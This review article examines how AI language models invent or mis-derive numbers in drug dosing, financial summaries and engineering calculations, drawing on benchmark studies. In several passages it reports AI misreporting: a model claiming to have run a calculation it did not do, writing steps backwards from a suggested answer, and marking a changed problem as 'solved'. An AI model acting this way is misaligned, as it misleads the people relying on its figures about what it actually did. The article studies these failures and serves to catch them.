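# Numerical fabrication by AI models in drug dosing, finance and engineering

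## What a fabricated number is and why small errors can be costly

Numerical fabrication occurs when an AI language model states a specific quantity that neither a source nor a valid calculation supports. The quantity may be a drug dose, a company's quarterly revenue or the tolerance on a machined shaft. It usually has a sensible unit and a believable number of digits, so readers cannot tell from its appearance that it is fabricated. A grounded figure, by contrast, is one that a reader can trace to a named source or to a calculation from sourced inputs.

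Researchers more often call fabricated numbers "numerical hallucinations", but they define the term differently. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, note that it has no universally accepted definition and use it for miscounting, miscopying, swapping one number for another and inventing numbers. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, use a narrower definition for summaries of financial text, counting a value as a hallucination if they cannot trace it to the input. That test should also accept values that can be calculated from the input. For example, if a filing gives revenue of $120 million and costs of $90 million, a profit of $30 million is grounded even if the filing doesn't state it.

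### Five faults that look alike

Li and Liu's experiment produced a pure case of fabrication. They took Mistral-7B, a small open model, trained it further on financial prose and had it summarise 240 passages, some synthetic and some from real annual reports. The phrase "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries, whatever the passage was about, and in none of the summaries from the original model. The figure has no source, unlike numbers produced by the four other kinds of error, which can all be traced to something.

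In an extraction error, the user supplies a document that contains the right number, but the model takes the wrong value, date, unit or scale from it. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, asked ten small open models for figures from US company filings and required a word-for-word quotation with each answer. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to September 2025. One model quoted the correct line, which holds four figures, but answered −2,874 million. The correct figure, 3,145 million, was in the next column. Nandula's automatic checker passed the reply because the quotation was genuine and contained the number the model gave. Extraction can also require inference. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a model that missed a patient's high cholesterol because it had to infer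 the condition from a prescription for atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug.

A recall error occurs when a model incorrectly reproduces a formula, constant or limit it learned in training, or uses an outdated version. MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease, exists in an older form and as MELD 3.0, and *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found that models sometimes apply one version where the test expects another. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists a smaller error in which the model omits a 0.85 multiplier that applies to women, making the result about 18% too high.

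The line between recall error and fabrication is blurry, and Wang and colleagues put a badly chosen formula and an invented one in the same category. A workable rule is to check whether the model's output is an outdated or garbled version of a real formula or limit. If nobody can find a real one that it matches in this way, the number is a fabrication.

An arithmetic error is a wrong result calculated from the right inputs and the right rule. For example, a child who weighs 18 kg should get 270 mg of a drug dosed at 15 mg per kilogram, but a model might write 240 mg. In medical calculations, Krohn-Grimberghe found these errors mostly in powers and logarithms of decimal numbers.

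The last fault is a correct number that answers the wrong question. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total stayed within a 4,000 mg daily maximum, although the single-dose limit also mattered. An extraction error such as "The nine-month figure was −2,874 million" is a false statement, whereas "the daily total is 4,000 mg" is true but doesn't settle the user's question. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for model failures on company filings, separating failures of comprehension from failures to retrieve the right text.

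All five faults appear on the page as a number with a unit. Distinguishing them matters because a remedy for one may not fix another. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025), wrongly recalled or misapplied formulas and rules accounted for most failures when models worked without help. When a program did the calculation in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, the remaining errors came from extraction in 80 cases and from the generated program in 66.

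Li and Liu's results suggest that better arithmetic will not stop fabrication, because learning to calculate did not teach their model when to leave a number out. A version trained only on calculation got 32% of 50 financial problems right to within 1%, while the original got none. But when they added calculation exercises and accounting questions to the summarising model's training, the share of summaries that their detector flagged for an invented currency amount rose from 82.5% to 90.8%.

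### Numbers as text

A language model writes its answer in pieces called tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. It picks each token as a likely continuation of the text so far, so it produces numbers the same way it produces words. Tokens don't always line up with place value. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of 12345 as a single token and 12346 as two, 123 and 46. The model also writes from left to right, while a person adding on paper starts with the units and carries leftwards. One well-known result is that models have claimed 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Writing out the working first can help. On problems with unusually long numbers, Ni found that extended reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 from 63.4% to 85.0%, though it lowered accuracy on ordinary lengths from 92.5% to 86.4%. But the working is also made of tokens,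 and the system does no separate calculation unless it runs program code or calls a calculator.

### What a small slip can do

A decimal point one place out changes a dose tenfold. A two-year-old boy died in March 2024 after treatment for dangerously low potassium at a children's hospital in Florida, and his mother has sued. According to Mainstreet Daily News' *Mother files wrongful death suit after toddler overdose at UF Health*, she alleges that he received 1.5 millimoles of potassium on 2 March, a dose that matched his weight and blood results, and that the next day's order was for 15. The Independent's *Family claims their toddler died after hospital staff misread medication* identifies the drug as potassium phosphate and reports that, according to her complaint, he received the second of two doses at 8:28 in the evening and was in cardiac arrest by 9:02. She also alleges that the pharmacy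 system had raised a red flag but the treatment went ahead. The hospital declined to comment, citing patient privacy.

These are a plaintiff's claims about a human error, and no language model was involved. Gupta (2026), in *A dose of caution*, an essay for clinicians, describes the death as the result of a missed decimal point and discusses it alongside warnings from the US drug regulator about patients who took up to 20 times the intended amount of drugs such as semaglutide. A wrong number from a model can look just as ordinary as this one. Fifteen is a normal number on a drug order, and a reader has to know that this child weighed 21 pounds to notice the error.

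Confusing units can do more damage than misplacing a decimal point. Wang and colleagues describe errors that include treating a laboratory value of 134 micromoles per litre as 134 milligrams per decilitre. For creatinine, the waste product that doctors measure to judge how well the kidneys work, 134 micromoles per litre is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, so the mistake inflates the value nearly ninetyfold.

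In finance, the usual error is one of scale. Companies report most amounts in their accounts in thousands or millions and state the unit in a heading, sometimes far from the figure. An entry of 4,200 means $4.2 million if the unit is thousands, but $4.2 billion if it is millions. Of the 944 wrong answers that got past Nandula's checker, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, and another 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column.

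Accountants make the same mistake. US companies file their reports both as readable pages and as data tagged for computers, and the two do not always agree. *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019), by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, describes a company whose publicly held shares were worth $800 million on the page and $8 billion in the data. A later SEC notice (2020) concerns companies that reported their number of shares twice, once with three extra zeros. XBRL US (2025), a body concerned with the tagging format, relayed another reminder from SEC staff, about a company that had reported $78 million as $78.

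Engineering adds a different difficulty, because a formula can magnify a modest error in its inputs. Take a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries a uniform load. It sags most in the middle, by

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

where w is the load per metre, L the span, E the stiffness of the material and I a measure of how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. A load 10% too high gives a deflection 10% too high. A span 10% too long gives one 46% too high, because the span enters to the fourth power and 1.1⁴ is 1.46. The opposite slip is the more dangerous one: with a span 10% too short, the calculated deflection comes out 34% too low, and the beam looks stiffer than it is. An engineer who wants the deflection right to within 5% needs the span right to within about 1.2%.

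### How close is close enough

Every test of a model's numbers needs an acceptance band, the distance from the reference answer within which a number counts as correct. Researchers choose very different bands. MedCalc-Bench, the widely used test of medical calculation that Krohn-Grimberghe audited, allows 5% on questions with a formula but requires an exact match on scores that add up points. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a test built from exam-style engineering problems, allows roughly 0.2%. The table shows how four such rules apply to a reference answer of 50.00 when the model's answer also has two decimal places.

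| Test | Permitted distance | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench formula questions, in Krohn-Grimberghe | 5% | 47.50 to 52.50 |
| Financial calculations, in Li and Liu | 1% | 49.50 to 50.50 |
| Engineering problems, in Gull and colleagues | 0.2%, or one unit in the last digit | 49.90 to 50.10 |
| Medical calculations, in Wang and colleagues | 0.005 | 50.00 only |

An answer of 51 is right under the first rule and wrong under the other three, so an accuracy score means little without knowing the band used. Wang and colleagues argue that the 5% band hides serious faults. When they cleaned the MedCalc-Bench data, tightened the band and graded the formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

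How tight a tolerance band should be depends on how the number will be used. A 5% error in a beam's deflection may not matter if the load is even more uncertain. But a 5% error in the diameter of a 50 mm shaft is 2.5 mm, and the shaft will not fit its bearing. If a company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $96 million, overstating revenue by 5% raises its reported profit from $4 million to $9 million. When the number is a maximum, a sensible band may allow a wide margin below the true value but none above it. If the most a patient may take at once is 1,000 mg, an answer of 1,050 mg is within 5% but over the limit.

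Passing also doesn't show where a number came from. A fabricated figure can fall inside the band by luck, and an answer that looks sound can rest on faulty working. Gull and colleagues recalculated the steps that eleven models displayed in reaching correct final answers. For the worst model, the check flagged 23.2% of those correct answers for containing at least one displayed calculation whose result did not follow from its inputs.

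So the user has to set the permitted error before testing a model, based on what the number is for and the consequences of a mistake. Someone who sets it after seeing the scores will be tempted to choose one that the model passes. The user then tests the model on questions with known answers that resemble the real ones. In actual use, the user supplies the formula, has program code do the calculation, and checks the result's units, limits and totals. If an input is missing or a check fails, the system should withhold the number. A qualified person reviews any number that passes before anyone gives the dose, publishes the figure or cuts the steel.

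## How a model arrives at a plausible wrong number

Most causes of a plausible wrong number leave traces, which a user can often find by asking the model a few more questions.

### Digit habits

In many collections of real numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881, when he saw that the early pages of books of logarithms were more worn than the later ones. The physicist Frank Benford confirmed it in 1938 on more than 20 sets of data. Economic records, population counts and scientific measurements tend to follow it.

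Language models learn from text full of such numbers. Shao and colleagues counted the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text and found a skew close to the one Benford's law predicts. They then assembled seven sets of problems, from subtraction to finding the next term in a sequence, whose correct answers use the digits 0 to 9 equally often. An unbiased model would write each digit about 10% of the time, but all the open models they tested wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were scarce.

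Shao and colleagues also identified the first wrong digit in each incorrect answer. In Mistral-7B, these digits were skewed even more towards small values, and their distribution was close to Benford's curve. A reasonable interpretation is that the model's learned bias towards small digits determines the digit when its calculation fails to.

To test whether the habit causes errors, Shao and colleagues looked for the neurons (small units in the network) that push hardest towards the digit 1. They switched off the top 0.01% of these only while the model was writing digits. Across four models and four kinds of problem, the digit 1 became less common every time. The change corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers. For example, one model had reduced a problem to 366k = 5,856 but gave k as 161. With the neurons off, it gave the correct value, 16. But the change also spoiled some answers that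 had been right, so overall accuracy moved by no more than 1.4 percentage points in either direction. Digit habits therefore explain a small part of these models' errors. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Shao and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the training text caused the habit.

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied models' preferences for particular numbers by asking three small Qwen models for a number between 1 and 40, with any answer in that range acceptable. Setting the output of a single neuron to zero in each model raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77% in one model, 0% to 69% in another and 15% to 95% in the third. A hundred other neurons, matched for the size of their connections, had almost no effect. Huang and Liu found no single neuron that met their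 criteria in two larger models, and they leave open where the preference comes from.

Models' number habits seem to come partly from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability that open models gave to each whole number when asked for a random one. Tuning made the choice less even in all 15 pairs of models that Ansari could compare. Before tuning, the models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict. Afterwards they chose them at most 12% as often. Larger models have number habits too. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 leading models for random numbers from 15 statistical distributions, one number per request. Ten failed on every distribution.

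Picking a random number is a different task from stating a dose, and none of these experiments shows that a fabricated revenue figure comes from such a preference. But they weaken some signs that people rely on. Tuned models avoid round numbers even when asked to pick at random, so a precise-looking figure such as 47.3 is weak evidence of a real measurement. Different answers to a repeated question are a warning, but getting the same answer twice is only weak evidence that it is right. One of Ansari's models, Gemma 3 4B, put virtually all its probability on 17 when asked for a number from 1 to 30, so it would give the same arbitrary answer almost every time.

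Auditors sometimes use Benford's law to look for invented figures, because people who make up numbers tend to spread the digits too evenly. The test may work poorly on a model whose invented figures are skewed toward the same digits as real data.

A more useful check is to compare every number the model repeats from the question with the original, digit by digit. Another of the errors that Shao and colleagues corrected began when the model copied 14,100 from the problem as 14,110 on the first line of its working. After a mistake like this, the answer can be wrong even if every later step is correct.

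### Arithmetic inside the network

When a model adds two numbers without running code, it does not seem to use the method taught in schools. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it worked out 36 + 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out its last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

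The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A person would add the numbers that way, but the network had not. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them without such a guide.

Other models may use other methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and found that the models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by rotating along it, much as a clock hand moves forward by a number of hours. A user would not learn this by asking the models how they add, either.

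The parallel paths could also produce a wrong sum that looks right. If the rough estimate were out by ten and the last digit correct, 36 + 59 would come out as 85 or 105. A person who checks only the final digit would accept either one. This error is a possibility to test for, since Anthropic's summary does not measure how often it happens.

Working that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it continues. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested this on short problems in which one unknown depends on another. Before the model had written any working, a probe (a simple program trained to read values from the network's internal state) could recover the intermediate value 64% of the time. Even so, the working did not appear to be a write-up of a problem already solved. The experiment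 found no sign that the model used the early value in its written steps, where it computed the value from the numbers in the problem.

The steps a model writes out are not always the ones it used to reach its answer. Anthropic's researchers saw both cases in the same model, Claude. Asked for a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and its internal activity matched that step. Asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they supplied a suggested answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to that answer. The researchers warn that their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, even on short questions, so a missing trace does not prove that no calculation took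 place.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other evidence on this point. In several experiments, models followed a hint in the question but left it out of their written reasoning. Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Some models keep writing steps long after the answer has stopped changing. Researchers often assume more than this evidence supports. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) estimates that, of 1,000 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 that used step-by-step reasoning, 217 also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

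A model's written working is poor evidence of how it reached a number. If a reply ends "= 270 mg" after three tidy lines, the model might have reached 270 through those lines, or it might have started from 270 and filled them in. The working is still useful because a reader can check each line with a calculator. If the lines hold up when recalculated from sourced inputs, it hardly matters how the model got the number, but tidy working that nobody has recalculated is no reason to trust it.

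The cosine example shows why users should check a model's claim to have used a calculator or run code. The system's log should contain a record of that call, and without one the user should treat the claim as unsupported. Users should also keep their own estimate out of the question. "I make the margin 12%, can you confirm?" gives the model the kind of hint that Anthropic's researchers supplied. Asking for the margin without mentioning 12% gives a more independent check.

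### Training that makes figures expected

A model can also learn that a certain kind of text should contain figures. Li and Liu, whose model kept writing "USD 3.3 billion", tested what kind of training produced this. They prepared three sets of examples for Mistral-7B: about 2,000 on financial calculation, about 1,000 on the style and vocabulary of financial reports, and 500 question-and-answer examples about finance and accounting. They trained one version on the style examples alone and another on all three sets.

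Each version summarised 240 passages. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, only percentages or statements such as "debt remained stable", so any sum of money in their summaries had to be invented. An automatic detector flagged summaries that gave amounts in a currency that did not match the passage. The table gives the share of summaries it flagged.

| Passages | Number | Original model | Style training | Style, questions and calculation |
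|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Real, no amounts | 40 | 2.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0.0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Real, with amounts | 40 | 35.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| All, as published | 240 | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

(Li and Liu's abstract gives 98% for the last version, but their results give 90.8%.)

The style training clearly led the model to supply amounts that weren't in the passage. When a passage contained no amounts, the style-trained model almost always supplied one, while the original model almost never did. The 35% for the original model came from false positives. Li and Liu inspected those summaries and found that the model had copied real amounts in a format that triggered the detector. The same fault may have inflated the other two figures in that row.

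The paper's claim that calculation training makes fabrication worse has weaker support. The overall fabrication rate rose, but the entire increase came from the synthetic passages with amounts. On the 80 real excerpts, the rate fell from 90% to 77.5%, which is still very high.

The version trained on everything had seen more than three times as many examples as the style-trained one, so Li and Liu also trained a control on 3,500 style examples, the same total as the full version. The detector flagged 64.6% of the control's summaries, and they argue from this that the type of data, not the amount, raised the rate. But on synthetic passages the control tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented amounts and lowered its rate. Li and Liu accept this but maintain that the 26-point gap between the control and the fully trained version is unaffected.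 That is hard to accept, because an artificially low rate for the control makes the gap look larger. Li and Liu also added the calculation examples and the accounting questions together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The paper calls this mechanism template injection, meaning that the model inserts memorised phrases and amounts regardless of what the passage contains. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the style-trained model's summaries. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the fully trained version and in none from the style-trained one, so each round of training taught the model different amounts. A passage from a real Nvidia filing reported 142% growth in data centre revenue but gave no sums of money. The original model repeated the 142% figure. The style-trained model wrote that the company had revenue of $1.3 billion, growth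 of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million, and that operating income had declined.

Seven of the eight recurring amounts that Li and Liu list begin with the digit 1, a pattern they do not comment on. These amounts may simply have been common in the training examples. But the pattern would also be expected if the amounts were partly a result of the digit bias that Shao and colleagues found, also in a version of Mistral-7B.

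Template injection makes sense because this kind of training makes the model more likely to produce text that resembles the examples. If nearly every example summary reports revenue, growth and cash flow, the model learns that a summary has those parts. It sees few or no examples in which cash flow should be left out. Scoring that rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for a blank also makes the model more likely to fill in a figure.

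It is uncertain how far this result applies to current models. Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and is tiny by today's standards, and Li and Liu trained only a small set of added parameters. The 82.5% figure is therefore not an estimate for a leading model in late 2026. The original model does show, however, that even a small general-purpose assistant can leave amounts out until further training removes the habit.

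Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how that restraint works and how it might fail in a larger model. Claude declined to answer by default, and internal activity linked to a familiar name switched that default off. This could happen even when the model had little other information about the person, and it then made something up. Anthropic's examples involve people and sports. A question about a famous company's second-quarter capital spending seems similar if the model never learned the figure, though the experiment did not test amounts.

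The finding applies most directly to organisations that adapt a small open model to their own house style. Template injection is easy to detect in these models because the same amounts appear in answers on unrelated subjects. The tester runs 20 or 30 unrelated passages through the model and searches the replies for repeated figures. Some of the passages should contain no amounts, so that any sum of money in their summaries is a fabrication that the tester can spot without financial expertise.

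### Competing versions of a formula

Many wrong numbers come from real formulas. Doctors estimate the kidneys' filtration rate from creatinine in the blood. The usual equation has the form

eGFR = μ × min(S/α, 1)^β₁ × max(S/α, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black)

where S is the creatinine level, α is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and the other Greek letters are constants fitted to patient data. The 2009 version set ε at 1.159, which raised the result by about 16% for Black patients. The 2021 version removed that factor, because the scientific consensus had rejected it.

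Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, tested which version of the equation models use when they estimate the rate directly. They invented 20,000 patients, asked three models to estimate the rate for each, and calculated which constants best fitted the answers. The race factor was 1.153 for GPT-4, almost exactly the withdrawn value. It was 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than in any version of the equation, and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, close to no adjustment. With GPT-4's factor, a Black patient whose estimate should be 55 would get 63, which is on the other side of 60, a common cut-off in kidney disease.

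The models' answers were too high on average to have come from the 2009 equation alone. For these patients, that equation gives an average of 97.4 and the 2021 equation gives 92.7, while GPT-4's answers averaged 111.7 and Claude's 108.9. The answers also clustered around particular values, whereas a formula would spread them smoothly. It looks as if the models produced a typical-looking rate and adjusted it in roughly the directions that the old equation would. This falls somewhere between a recall error and a fabrication. All three models are now old, and current ones may well have dropped the race factor.

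Sometimes the formula is right and the disagreement is over what goes into it. The Cockcroft-Gault equation, which doctors use to adjust drug doses for weak kidneys, is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

multiplied by 0.85 for women. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) points out that "weight" here can mean actual, ideal or adjusted weight. Take a man of 60 with a creatinine of 1.0 who weighs 120 kg and whose ideal weight is 70 kg. His clearance is 133 with the actual weight and 78 with the ideal one. Both answers come from correct arithmetic on the right equation.

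Programmers face the same ambiguity. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, programmed the equation and ran it on the inputs recorded in MedCalc-Bench. The program matched only 51% of the benchmark's answers, because the type of weight used in the benchmark depends on the patient's body-mass index. Reference answers can also be wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe found that the benchmark's calculator for the 2021 filtration equation used 0.7 for men where the equation has 0.9.

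In engineering, the wrong number often comes from a simpler formula that holds only under certain conditions. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on mechanics problems that combine effects textbooks usually treat separately, such as elastic bending and permanent deformation. The best models solved nearly all of them, while most wrong answers from mid-ranked models matched a recognisable textbook shortcut. These shortcuts can be hard to spot because they may get part of the problem right. For a curved strip that snaps through when pressed in the middle, one shortcut gives the critical force to within 0.3% but gets the bending moment at the clamps wrong by 68%. An engineer who checked the force against a known value would have good reason to trust the rest.

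*TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test based on heat-shield calculations for hypersonic vehicles, treats unstated assumptions and formulas used without checking where they are valid as dangerous, even when the answer is right. The same formula will fail on the next problem if the conditions change.

A user can ask for the formula, its year and its constants, and compare them with the official source. But a model that describes its addition wrongly could also describe its formula wrongly. A stronger test is to change one input and see how the answer changes, as Han and colleagues did on a larger scale. The estimates for two patients who differ only in race should have a ratio of 1.00 under the 2021 filtration equation and about 1.16 under the 2009 one. Under Cockcroft-Gault, a woman's estimate should be 0.85 times that of a man who otherwise matches her. For a uniformly loaded beam on two supports,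 doubling the span while keeping the load per metre the same should multiply the sag by 16. If the sag is multiplied by 8, the model is using a different formula.

### Missing inputs filled with typical values

A formula needs all its inputs, and documents often lack one. If a clinical note does not mention a test, the result could have been normal or abnormal, or nobody may have done the test. A model that has to return a number can assume the usual value for the missing input.

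Vera Zúñiga measured the effect of assuming that missing information is normal, using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six medical calculators, most of which sort patients into risk categories. In half of the cases, the note did not contain enough information to determine the category. A system that asked for the missing information put 99.4% of patients in the right category. When the same system treated everything missing as normal, it put 91.2% in the right category and 8.5% in a category that was too low. Most of the errors underestimated risk because a normal result adds no points in most risk scores, so treating a missing abnormal result as normal lowers the total.

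One missing test result can change a patient's risk category on the HEART score for chest pain. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. Suppose a patient's note supports 2 points but does not mention troponin, a blood marker of heart damage that can add up to 2 more. The true score could be from 2 to 4. A model that assumes troponin was normal will report a score of 2, which is low risk, and a reader cannot tell from that score that the test was missing.

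Real documents have many such gaps. Vera Zúñiga also examined 584 published case reports and found that only 52% contained enough information to determine the category; for HEART, the figure was 13%. MedCalc-Bench treats unmentioned findings as absent or normal, so a model can score well on it by making the same assumption, which would be unsafe in a hospital.

The system in that experiment followed a fixed rule, so the 8.5% measures the effect of the assumption, not how often models make it on their own. In a separate test, a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, was given the list of inputs and could ask a simulated doctor questions. It answered before it had enough information in only 0.2% of cases, or 2.7% when the doctor sometimes gave vague or wrong replies.

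Without that kind of setup, models do worse. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models did well on complete questions but declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of the time when a necessary fact was missing. In some replies, the model noted in its reasoning that something was missing but still gave a definite answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports similar behavior in research agents, systems that search for sources and write reports. When a request left out something important, the agents most often proceeded without mentioning it. When they did mention it, they usually stated an assumption and continued rather than asking the user.

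Some of the strongest current models also replace an input that cannot be right. Yang and Wang made 30 of their mechanics problems impossible by changing one value or assumption. Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 attempts. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and marked the original as "solved". In one problem, a gauge reading showed the end of a beam moving down by 2.84 mm, although the other data meant it must lift. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, set the reading aside and returned the answer for a lifting beam.

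An engineer might want exactly this from a colleague, provided the engineer reads the note. In five of the 11 replies, though, the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured fields that a program would read. Software that collects only the status and the numbers would pass on a correct solution to a different problem from the one the model was given.

Users can test for silent assumptions by removing a necessary input from a question they have already solved. If the model still gives a number, they can often work out what it assumed. Suppose the question asks for the Cockcroft-Gault clearance of a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0 but leaves out his weight. If the model answers 78, it used a weight of 78 × 72 / 80, or about 70 kg, the weight of a standard adult in many textbooks. If the patient weighs 50 kg, his clearance is 56.

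## Testing models on drug doses

Whether a dose is right depends on who is taking it and when, so a test question has to include those details as well as the arithmetic. If a woman has taken two paracetamol tablets and wants two more, the answer depends on the strength of the tablets, when she took the first two and how much paracetamol she has taken in the past day. For many drugs, the right dose also depends on the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines. The tester also needs a documented limit, such as the one on the packet, to mark the answer against.

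Some of the questions should leave out one of these facts, because people often do so when they ask about their own medicines. A test also needs both permitted and prohibited doses, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on prohibited doses alone. High scores on MedCalc-Bench, the calculation test that Krohn-Grimberghe audited, are weak evidence about how a model handles drug doses, because calculating a risk score doesn't involve earlier doses or a product label.

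### Another dose of paracetamol

Kousar and colleagues' test, DoseBench (2026), has 230 questions about adults taking paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the US) or ibuprofen. They took 145 from Reddit posts and adapted most of the rest from existing sets of medical questions. Two annotators compared each question with the US product labels and agreed on 222 of the 230. In the final set, 74 questions describe permitted doses, 114 describe prohibited ones, and 42 are ambiguous because a necessary fact is missing or the decision needs a clinician's judgement. For instance, one person asked about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol after a first 500 mg hadn't worked, but didn't say when they took the first dose.

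The labels set several limits at once. For Extra Strength Tylenol, a US brand of paracetamol in 500 mg caplets, an adult may take two caplets every six hours and no more than six in 24 hours. Suppose someone takes two at 2 p.m., two at 8 p.m. and two at 2 a.m., and wants two more at 8 a.m. The dose is within the single-dose limit and six hours have passed, but it would bring the 24-hour total to 4,000 mg, above the label's limit of 3,000 mg. The person has to wait until 2 p.m., when the first dose drops out of the 24-hour window.

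The paracetamol case mentioned earlier came from a Reddit user who asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. The total equals the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose is twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. If the product is Extra Strength Tylenol, the total also exceeds the label's daily limit. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, checked only the total and approved the plan, rating its confidence 9 out of 10.

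When another user asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, the same model answered no, explained that the usual maximum single dose is 1,000 mg, and again gave its confidence as 9 out of 10. So its approval of 2,000 mg doesn't look like a recall error. The user who asked about 2,000 mg had already added up the daily total in the question, which may have steered the model towards the daily limit and away from the single-dose limit.

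Kousar and colleagues put every question to eight models five times and took each model's most common answer. Their main safety measure is the false approval rate, the share of prohibited doses that a model says are allowed:

false approval rate = prohibited doses approved / all prohibited doses

The table gives the results when the models saw only the question and the instructions for answering. All figures are percentages.

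| Model | False approval rate | Accuracy | Agreement across five runs | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.0 | 53.0 | 86.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 14.9 | 54.8 | 93.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.8 | 62.2 | 87.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.6 | 57.8 | 90.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 53.0 | 82.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.0 | 49.6 | 80.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.2 | 54.3 | 92.6 | 9.5 |
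| Mistral-7B | 60.5 | 44.8 | 85.1 | 7.1 |

The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, which is poor, since a program that answered no to everything would score 49.6%. Their false approval rates varied much more. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini were about equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 16 of the 114 prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 55.

A model can also have a low false approval rate because it often avoids answering yes or no. GPT-5.6-terra approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses but rejected only 48.2%. For nearly all the rest, it must have called the question ambiguous. That is safer than approving the dose, but a person about to take 1,500 mg at once needs to be told not to.

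These figures do not describe the best systems of late 2026. Five of the eight models are small or mid-sized open models, and Kousar and colleagues ran the two newest, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra, with their reasoning mode switched off. Some of the errors also depend on the marking rules. For example, the annotators treated most questions about side effects as ambiguous, which is open to reasonable disagreement.

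### Consistent answers and supplied facts

Every model's answers matched across runs far more often than they were correct, by 25 to 40 percentage points. If a model compares the 2,000 mg plan with only the daily maximum on all five runs, it gives five matching wrong answers, and a majority vote is wrong too. Stated confidence was hardly more useful. GPT-5.6-terra's confidence averaged 9.2 out of 10 on correct answers and 8.6 on incorrect ones.

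One possible remedy is open-book prompting, which gives the model the rules so that it doesn't have to remember them. Kousar and colleagues repeated the test with a sheet of dosing limits and warnings in the prompt. Accuracy rose for all eight models, by a median of 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5.6-terra gained the most, rising from 54.8% to 67.0%. But six of the eight became worse at recognising ambiguous questions, and the share that GPT-5.4-mini recognised fell from 69.0% to 33.3%. The median change in the false approval rate was zero.

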